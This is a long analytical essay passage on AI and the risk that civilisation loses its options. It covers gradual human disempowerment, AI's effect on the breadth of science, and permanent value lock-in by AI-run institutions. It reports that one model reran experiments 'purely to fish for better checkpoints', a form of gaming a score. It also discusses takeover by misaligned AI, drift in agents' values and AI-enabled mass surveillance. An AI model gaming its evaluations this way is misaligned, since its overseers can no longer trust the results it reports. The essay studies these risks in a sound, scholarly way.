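If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that pressure weakens. Suppose half of a country's workers go on strike. If labour produces 60 percent of national income, the strike might cost the country roughly 30 percent of that income. If labour's share has fallen to 6 percent, the same strike costs 3 percent, and the government can wait for the strike to end.

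States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxes, so they can give their citizens less attention. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so a state that needs its citizens less does not always stop serving them.

People could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. A company that insists on slow human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind a rival. Each can improve its own position by handing more decisions to AI, while people's overall influence shrinks. People might stay rich throughout, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can no longer afford necessities.

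Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would fix the economic problem but make the political one more dangerous. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes this conclusion. He argues that people may stop earning wages but will still own the companies and machines, and their AI systems can invest for them. Governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. People with money also decide which films and books are worth making, whoever makes them. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners and officials, which is a serious danger but leaves some people in control.

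This reply assumes that developers have solved alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what people want. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would then let themselves lose power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. Davidson guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A gradual process would also give people time to notice and respond.

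In a discussion titled *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that even perfectly loyal AI advisers might not be able to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several countries in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, they might reach a settlement or find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. The author is not certain which, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

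Legal ownership can also give less control than it seems to. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend them. But people who are losing power often notice and fight back. It took a civil war and a revolution, as well as slow change, to take control of spending from British monarchs.

Jedlička makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if nobody would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to cause political upheaval, which could redirect or halt its development.

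This makes a smooth and unopposed decline less likely, but resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a government may end up stronger after crushing a revolt, and that people could still lose control permanently. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, resistance will work better while strikes are still costly.

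Davidson's reply is strong against the claim that every human would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most would. If most people can no longer influence decisions, it may make little practical difference to them whether machines or a few owners make those decisions.

### From less variety to fewer options

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Studies of diversity provide little evidence about the first condition and almost none about the second.

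An idea can become rare without becoming unavailable. If the share of people who hold some view falls from 10 percent to one in a million, that view will hardly register in a measure of diversity. But in a world of 8 billion, about 8,000 people will still hold it, and others can read about it in old books. A small group is more likely to lose an idea entirely. If each member of a team of 100 has an independent 1 percent chance of thinking of an idea, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody will. As people's thinking becomes more alike, teams and companies are therefore likely to lose some of their options long before a civilisation loses any.

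An idea remains a real option, though, only if people can also act on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control over its future as its collective capacity to set and reset its goals. The 8,000 people might find that everyone else consults assistants that dismiss their view, and that no institution needs their cooperation. The idea would survive, but a future based on it might no longer be possible.

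To find out whether a loss of variety is reversible, researchers would have to take the AI away and see whether the variety returns. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot answers, which would let researchers assign users to different versions at random. After a year, they could remove the extension and track whether users' opinions spread out again. If half of the remaining loss disappeared every month, 98 percent of the original loss would be gone after six months. If none disappeared, researchers could not tell from a short follow-up whether the effect was permanent or would last for decades. The trial would also reveal little about people who had grown up with AI, since they would have no earlier habits to return to.

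## Does AI widen or narrow the search for new scientific ideas?

Science adds options that nobody knew existed, such as vaccines and radio. If AI narrowed scientific research, a civilisation could miss discoveries without learning what it had missed. AI might narrow research by drawing researchers towards the same few topics, but it might also widen it by trying ideas that people had dismissed.

### Was science stuck already?

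In a paper from April 2026, Mabrok argues that science settled into a local minimum long before AI could have pushed it there. He assigns every scientific framework (a set of concepts, notation and methods) a penalty with three parts: how much it leaves unexplained, how hard it makes calculating predictions, and how far it hides nature's underlying structure. Scientists tend to work on whatever problem their current tools can almost solve. Mabrok compares this with the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

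Mabrok describes several pressures that keep scientists using established methods. People find it easier to think in pictures and straight lines. Three centuries of calculus encourage physicists to describe fluids as smooth and continuous, although fluids consist of separate molecules. Reviewers trained in one method judge papers that propose another, and funders ask for early results that a new approach cannot yet supply. He adds that wars and empires spread the winners' methods, whether or not those were the best.

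The cost is harder to determine than this suggests, because Mabrok doesn't say how much weight each part should get. Suppose framework A scores 2 for unexplained phenomena, 6 for difficulty and 4 for obscurity, while framework B scores 5, 3 and 3. With equal weights, B has the lower cost, 11 against 12. If unexplained phenomena count double, A has the lower cost, 14 against 16. Two scientists could therefore agree on every fact about both frameworks and still disagree about which is better.

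### The case of significance testing

Mabrok's clearest example of institutional habit is the significance test, the standard way to decide whether a result could be due to chance. A researcher testing a treatment calculates the p-value, the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if the treatment had no effect. If the p-value is below 5 percent, the result counts as significant.

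The chance that a significant result is wrong can be far higher than 5 percent, the figure many people infer from the 5 percent significance threshold. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect half of the true ones. They get 50 correct significant results and 45 false ones, which is 5 percent of the 900 false hypotheses, so almost half of their discoveries are wrong. In the replication crisis, many published findings failed when other teams repeated the studies. Mabrok blames much of this on misuse and misunderstanding of p-values.

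He thinks Bayesian statistics would be better. Researchers start with a probability that the hypothesis is true and update it as data come in, which answers the question they care about. The calculations were once impractical, but computers have made them manageable. Journals still require p-values, textbooks teach them and reviewers expect them, so a researcher who switches alone bears most of the burden. The two firms with the old document format faced the same problem.

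The example supports only part of the thesis. At a local minimum no small change should help, but here one might. If the researchers lowered the significance threshold from 5 to 0.5 percent without enlarging their studies, the share of false discoveries would fall from 47 to about 18 percent. They would also detect only about 20 true effects instead of 50, so whether the change helps depends on how much it matters to miss a true effect.

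The Bayesian answer also has a weakness, because it depends on the starting probability, and researchers often disagree about what that should be. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, only 9 percent of the significant results would be wrong. Scientists can report both analyses in the same paper, so they don't have to switch from one framework to the other.

### Four objections

Mabrok considers four objections to his thesis, including that science does escape local minima, as it did with Darwin's theory of evolution and with quantum mechanics. He replies that such escapes are too rare and too small, and that quantum mechanics gave up certainty but kept differential equations. But he gives no standard for how often escapes should happen, and physicists may have kept differential equations because they work.

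Critics could also say that theories have to fit the evidence, which leaves little room for a very different theory that is much better. Mabrok points out that theories with identical predictions can differ in usefulness. Newton's mechanics, which works with forces, and Lagrange's, which works with energies, predict the same motions, but Lagrange's extends much more easily to fields and gravity. The example answers the objection well because it shows that evidence alone does not determine the framework. It is weaker as evidence that scientists get trapped in one framework, since physicists found Lagrange's version and now teach both.

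Mabrok considers the objection that current frameworks may be the best that human minds can use. He replies that computers and training keep changing what people can work with, and that even the frameworks people can understand must include several local optima. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that our current optimum is a poor one.

The remaining objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible landscapes. Mabrok replies that nature is regular, so some methods do search it better than others, and that we have no reason to think step-by-step improvement is one of them. But step-by-step improvement is also more likely to succeed on regular landscapes than on random ones, so regularity helps ordinary science as well as its rivals.

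### Can anyone check that a better framework exists?

Researchers can show that a better framework exists by finding one, but a failed search does not rule one out. The comparison is easiest when the new framework is at least as good as the old one on every criterion and better on some, because the result then doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

Mabrok's best example is a theory of aerodynamic lift. The standard theory, which he attributes to Martin Kutta, works for wings with one sharp trailing edge but not for wings with several or none. Haithem Taha and his group at the University of California, Irvine, went back to a 19th-century principle of Heinrich Hertz's and used it to build a theory that matches Kutta's for wings with one sharp trailing edge and also covers the others.

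In every confirmed case of science being stuck with a worse framework, it later escaped, so we can't use these cases to estimate how many better frameworks remain out of reach. Present-day science is almost certainly not the best possible, because that would be an enormous coincidence. But this is a weak claim, since even the 50th best of a million possible frameworks would fall short of the best, and few people would call it a trap.

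Long-unsolved problems are also weak evidence that a field needs a new mathematical language. Mabrok suggests that turbulence may be so hard partly because differential equations are the wrong language for it. He mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, and which was still open when he wrote. OpenAI released an AI solution on 8 September 2026, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The problem is about those equations, so the long wait for a solution did not mean that mathematicians had to replace them. A different language might still suit turbulence better, since a solution to the problem is not a theory of turbulence.

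### Learning from old ideas

Mabrok identifies a difficulty with using AI to search further, which he calls the bootstrap paradox. AI systems learn from text that people wrote from inside the local minimum. If a better framework lies far from current ones, no text describes it, so a system that imitates existing text should mostly produce variations on what science already has.

He gives five reasons why this might not be fatal:

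- The training text includes abandoned ideas that nobody has tried on today's problems.
- It also records failures, and AI might find that several of them share a cause.
- AI systems have no careers to protect and no years invested in one method.
- They can manipulate formal structures without any attachment to a particular interpretation.
- Researchers could ask them to develop physics or chemistry from a different starting point, to see where another history might have led.

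The strongest reason to think AI could widen the search is that it could use abandoned ideas, since the training text already contains everything needed to do so. AI systems also have no careers to protect, but this is less reassuring. A system that learns to predict human writing may also learn which approaches scientists dismiss, and developers could reinforce this by rewarding answers that experts approve of.

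Even if AI can escape local minima, people may not use it to do so. Mabrok warns that AI could become the most powerful mechanism of lock-in yet by making existing frameworks more productive, which he says most current work on AI for science does.

Suppose a chemist solves two problems a year and would need five years to master a new formalism. Switching means giving up ten solutions. If AI triples the chemist's output with the old methods, switching means giving up thirty. But if AI also lets the chemist learn the new formalism three times as fast, the switch takes 20 months and the loss is ten again. By this reasoning, Mabrok's warning holds only if AI helps people use old frameworks more than it helps them learn or build new ones.

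### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for a narrowing of research in 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort titles and abstracts, and identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, that used AI.

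To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured how wide a region each sample covered. The median width for AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

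Papers that cited the same earlier work also interacted less if that work used AI, citing each other 22 percent less often. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" around popular topics and warn that science could become fixed on local maxima. They identified the supply of data as the main cause, since researchers use AI most where there is plenty to analyse.

Individual scientists have good reason to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. Their teams also averaged about 2.0 junior members instead of 2.9, which could reduce exploration. *Early-career researchers do more 'disruptive' science than veterans* (*Nature*, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 years of papers by about 12.5 million researchers, which found that newcomers are more likely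 to overturn existing ideas.

None of this shows that science as a whole has narrowed, because the 4.63 percent is a difference between two groups of papers, not a change over time. The total range of topics would shrink only if scientists who write AI papers abandoned other topics, which this comparison does not measure. Papers that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which could place them closer together even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers.

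However, the study also found that an AI paper and the papers that cite it together covered 3.46 percent more ground than a non-AI paper and those that cite it. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Most of their data come from the years before chatbots, and their method misses any use of AI that authors don't mention. Such use is now very common. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports that figure for papers from December 2025. Once nearly everyone uses AI, comparing users with non-users reveals little, and researchers would have to track the range of topics over time.

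### New moves in Go

Programs overtook the best human players of the board game Go within a few years, which allows a before-and-after comparison. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021.

Shin and colleagues found that players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these new moves became associated with better play. The researchers think the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition, but they do not claim that this was certainly the cause.

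A move can be new to people without making their play more varied. If every professional copied the same surprising move from one program, it would soon become standard, as may have happened with openings in chess. The program used to rate the moves also resembled the ones players learned from, so its ratings would tend to be higher for players who imitated those programs. This bias matters less in Go than it would elsewhere, because the programs' style of play wins games.

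### Proofs that surprised the experts

Mathematics offers stronger evidence that AI can leave a path people have settled on. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. Mathematicians came to believe that their best arrangement was essentially unbeatable. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a better one, as Alberto Romero's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* mentions a suggestion that Erdős's authority had pointed people in the wrong direction.

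In October OpenAI also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. Both results support Mabrok's hope that AI can pursue ideas that experts have ruled out.

The largest release came on 6 October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI tried a single model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt, and published 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles a solver can satisfy nearly all the rules at once, and in others hardly any. The conjecture states, roughly, that telling the two kinds apart is as hard as the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check quickly.

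Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). If Moshkovitz is right, the model found something missing from the literature despite the bootstrap paradox.

The theorem also answers, for algorithms, the kind of question that Mabrok leaves open for science. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that, if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee better approximations than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, for a wide range of problems. The exception would be if every problem with quickly checkable answers were also quickly solvable (P equals NP), which nobody has yet ruled out. Mathematicians can therefore sometimes show that there is nothing better to find,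 but scientists can't do this for frameworks because nobody has listed the possible frameworks or agreed on how to score them.

In these proofs, AI searched for answers to problems that people had already posed in existing mathematical language. Hao and colleagues worry that AI leads scientists to solve known problems instead of creating new ones, and the October release is consistent with that. Some mathematicians think choosing questions is the part of the work that remains for people. Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* describes an August 2026 meeting at OpenAI where mathematicians assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and set out to select the right problems to work on.

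### A check that luck can pass

AI has done less well at inventing methods for its own field. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published this technique, and the models had never seen it. The testers already knew that a better method existed, which avoids the main difficulty in testing Mabrok's thesis.

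GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its result, so the difficulty was in carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it. But the test used only one human method, which its inventors published because it worked. Many human teams with the same budget might also have failed.

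In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

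A reliable check makes rare successes usable. If an AI system has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, can pick out the correct attempt. A less reliable check that also passes 5 percent of wrong answers would accept about 3 right answers and 15 wrong ones from those 300 attempts, so five out of six accepted answers would be wrong.

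Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, but it varied by chance between training runs. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average look about 1.5 points better than the method is. By contrast, rerunning the proof checker Lean on a wrong proof gains nothing. Each experiment also used part of a limited budget, so the models could not try thousands of ideas.

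How reliably and easily ideas can be checked therefore explains much, though probably not all, of the difference between mathematics and AI research. Developers also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which may explain some of the rest.

Even after a computer has verified a proof, people still have to understand it. The Hindustan Times describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof does not match the version that Lean verified. Hansen thinks the verified version solves the problem, but mathematicians who want to learn from it have to work out what the argument is. Many of the recent proofs are almost impossible to read. Go players can try a new move in their next game, but mathematicians will find it hard to build new questions on the new constructions until they understand them.

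### Searching without a check

Mabrok's proposals for escaping the local minimum differ in how easy their results would be to judge. He suggests AI tools that match forgotten theories with current problems, as Taha did by hand. Present systems should suit this task well, because researchers can usually tell whether the old theory solves the problem. Tools that translate results from one formalism into another would also be fairly easy to check, since the predictions should stay the same.

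He also suggests asking AI to build a chemistry that starts from the density of electrons instead of from molecules and bonds. The result would be much harder to judge. It might at first do worse on everything chemists now measure, just as the workshop did worse after its first change, and nobody would know whether further work would make it better than existing chemistry.

Mabrok would also reserve money for research that challenges basic assumptions, and support it for longer than usual. Taha spent years studying the history and philosophy of mechanics without publishing anything from it. As in simulated annealing, funders would accept probable losses for the sake of a rare gain. If a funder supports 50 such programmes, each with an independent 2 percent chance of finding a better framework, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But several other teams may sincerely believe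 they have succeeded too, and the funder would still have to work out which was right.

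## Could advanced AI let a group fix a society's course for good?

Most of the traps described so far are accidents, but rulers have also tried to fix a society's course on purpose. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, and gave monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually returned, and people demolished many of the monuments.

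Finnveden and colleagues use this example and suggest that a ruler with artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have prevented the reversal. By AGI they mean AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has three steps:

1. AGI would let people store complicated values for a very long time without losing any detail.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions, run by AI systems, that faithfully pursue those values.
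3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years.

These claims are about what would be feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They are confident in the first step and in the claim that a dominant institution could survive disasters and rivals. They are less sure that its goals would stay the same, because they cannot rule out every cause of drift.

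Their confidence also depends on the time scale. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a society could last that long without changing at all. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

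### Storing a goal

The people who wrote the Bible have influenced others for thousands of years, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a stored mind could answer such questions. This mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning from an institution's founders what they wanted.

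A digital mind is a long string of 0s and 1s, so engineers can protect it by keeping several copies and correcting any digit that differs from the majority. Suppose each digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a century. If the engineers keep 25 copies and correct them once a century, a mind of 10 trillion digits has about a 0.5 percent chance of ending up with even one wrong digit in a million years.

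Without the regular repairs, each digit in each copy would have a 43 percent chance of being wrong after 10,000 years, and even a majority vote among the copies would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Modern error-correcting codes are as reliable as the repaired copies and need much less storage. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

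All these methods assume that errors are largely independent. A meteorite that hit a computer would destroy all its data at once, so the institution would also need to keep copies in many places. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Would the institution stay loyal?

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but the program's goals can still change. An AI system in charge of an institution has to keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it learns.

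Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the original system and start a fresh copy whenever an important question comes up. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

A fresh copy has no information about the present, so somebody has to brief it, and the briefing could influence its answer. The institution might start several copies and give them the same facts in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, it would know that something had gone wrong. Copies that had learned less could also question those that had learned more, and object if they proposed something that the original would clearly have rejected.

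The institution could also take a majority vote. If five judges each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. With 21 judges, the figure falls to about 1 in 740,000.

Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose each judge is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a flaw that misleads all of them at once. The majority of five is then wrong about 5.1 percent of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 5 percent. Copies of one AI system, like the identical advisers described earlier, probably share many errors. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random.

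A harder problem arises when the world changes so much that the concepts in a goal no longer clearly apply. Suppose an institution's task is to preserve democracy, which its founders understood as one vote for each adult. Centuries later, people can copy their minds, and one voter makes a million copies. Giving every copy a vote would let a person win any election by making enough copies, but giving only the original a vote would leave a million thinking beings with no say. The founders' stored minds could rule on this, but the founders never had a view on it, so it is unclear whether the ruling would preserve their goal or replace it.

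Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could refuse to consider such questions. It could choose an option that was safe but not the best, train simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments, and keep its main systems away from them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and new technology. This would probably work on Earth for a long time, but an institution that stopped technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

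### Doubts about stable minds

The second step also assumes that people can solve the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it. Its AI systems would not have to be smarter than people, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban faster rivals. Its founders might also accept a system that shared only most of their values if the alternative was to trust hundreds of future generations.

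Alignment could still fail gradually. Westover and Khandelwal describe a scenario in which AI agents drift away from their training as their memories grow longer, and each correction works only temporarily. Such a failure could also close off a society's future options. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people built very capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world, but they do not examine how stable that rule would be.

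The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an immortal mind would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive their members but often change what they value. Software can also last indefinitely, but it tends to stop working properly over time. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning could not affect them, as some people imagine.

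Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AGI's values might be spread throughout its mind, which is why they rely on fresh copies of the original. No firm has been able to bring back its founder, with unchanged opinions, to veto each new plan, and this weakens the comparison with firms. Hanson's point about software still matters, because the older the original becomes, the more it needs to learn before it can judge anything, and the more its judgement depends on whoever briefs it.

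Moral reflection might also lead different institutions to similar conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues' claim about a wide variety of stable values would then hold only for institutions that refused to reflect. This is only slightly reassuring, because a group that wants to fix its values for ever is more likely than most to refuse.

### What ended earlier regimes

Even a perfectly loyal institution could lose power. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have changed past regimes and suggest how advanced AI might remove each.

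| Source of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A single power or alliance governs the world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders have different ideas from old ones | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | People have already invented everything important, or one power is too far ahead for an invention to matter |
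| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |

A group would have to deal with all four threats to its power. Suppose the annual risk of losing power is 1 percent from foreign powers, 2 percent from a leader's death, 1 percent from new technology and 2 percent from rebellion. The total is about 6 percent, so the regime lasts about 17 years on average. If leaders stop dying, it lasts about 25 years. If the group also eliminates rebellion and foreign threats, the 1 percent risk from new technology still ends the regime after about a century on average.

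Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years without ageing. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age matters, while the regimes that survive tend to change when a leader dies.

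Foreign influence can change a society's course without an invasion. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated and no outside power could threaten it, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Finnveden and colleagues offer the list, which they don't present as complete, to show that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI. That seems right, but removing one source of change might make another worse. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but a flaw in its computers could affect every country at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because some hacks might be more dangerous in a centralised world.

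New technology could also create a conflict among an institution's goals. Suppose an institution wants to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new invention leads people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of the three. An institution that cares only about power never faces this choice, so it might last longer than one with all three goals.

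### Surviving disasters and watching everyone

Toby Ord estimated that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery, which adds up to about 63 percent over a million years. An institution run by AI would be safer, because diseases would not infect its machines and nuclear power could keep them running if an asteroid or a volcano filled the sky with dust.

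People who opposed the institution might be a greater danger. If AI systems did all the essential work, strikes would no longer weaken the institution, so its opponents would have to attack it.

To show that an institution could prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues consider having a loyal AI system watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output.

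The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost of surveillance would be about $3 trillion after 30 years, and AGI might also make the world far richer. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

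### Would the great powers agree?

The third step supposes that most of the world's powers agree to create the institution. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that this amounts to assuming world peace. MacAskill compared our time with China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became more rigid. Schliesser replies that historians also call this the Warring States period, and that many ideas flourished while no single empire ruled. He concludes that anyone who fears rigid values should ask which institutions prevent empires.

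Schliesser also doubts that technology naturally makes values more uniform. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years but also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation, and AI could do both.

These objections make the outcome look less likely but do not rule it out. It could also happen without general agreement. MacAskill thinks once AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than all the others. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, suggests that a lead of a few months might amount to several centuries of scientific progress. But both are forecasts, and rivals might catch up by copying the technology, or attack before the leader became too strong.

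AGI might also make agreements easier to reach. Countries often fail to make a deal because they can't trust each other to keep it. They could build AI systems that both sides can inspect, design them to enforce a treaty, and give them control of the weapons needed to do so. The countries would need to understand the systems' goals well enough to be sure that nobody had hidden another purpose in them.

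Without one dominant power, competition might keep societies changing. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that owners could copy digital minds much faster than the economy could grow. If governments allowed this, wages would soon fall to the minimum needed to keep a mind running, and poverty and war would then eliminate unsuccessful cultures, as they did among our ancestors. Hanson also expects digital minds to inherit the human habit of admiring people who change the culture, so their values would drift about as easily as ours.

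In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) writes that human culture also makes people's desires quite flexible, so our values would probably change a great deal even without AI. If so, a group that wants to keep its values from changing has to control human culture as well as its AI systems.

Karnofsky, who had an earlier exchange with Hanson about this, agrees that competition is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Competition might still end if one power gained a huge lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and kept to the agreement, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky is far from confident in this reasoning and calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of the essay series.

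### Who gets the stars?

Military technology sometimes favours defenders, as castles and trenches did until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that space settlement could give defenders a permanent advantage, because conquering another star system might be very difficult.

In that case, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. A group that owned 60 percent of the rockets when settlement began might hold about 60 percent of the stars for ever, even if it would have owned only 30 percent had settlement begun 20 years later. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could still sell or give away their stars, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

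This could happen soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. The spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

An easily defended territory preserves its owner's power but not necessarily the owner's values. A family that can never lose its land may still change its religion. Defence would therefore fix values only if combined with another method, such as the stored minds described above. Finnveden and colleagues think this combination could work over long distances. Each expedition could carry a perfect copy of the original values, along with rules for settling disagreements between branches that met again.

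The arrangement might also end if the settlers met aliens. Hanson expects any power from Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also expect a first meeting to be billions of years away, so this disagreement matters for claims about "for ever" but not about the next few million years.

### Starting with ten years

A group would not need all this technology at the start. Rulers who reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity use each period of secure power to secure another twice as long. If they had a 10 percent risk of losing power in each period, they would have a 35 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. If they faced the same risk every decade, their chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be less than 1 in 30,000.

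The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone is able to control the distant future. The rulers also might not intend to fix society's course permanently. AI could speed up inventions and power struggles so much that centuries' worth of upheaval might happen in a few years. Finnveden and colleagues think leaders might then need to make society far more stable just to live out their own lives. Once they had the surveillance and loyal AI systems to do that, making society even more stable might take little extra effort.

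Rulers have often tried to take the first step. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 of them died, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In 1978, the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot reportedly told party members to purify the party and the army. A Vietnamese invasion removed him from power in January 1979. These cases show that many rulers want to entrench their power, but also that something often interrupts the process before a second or third period.

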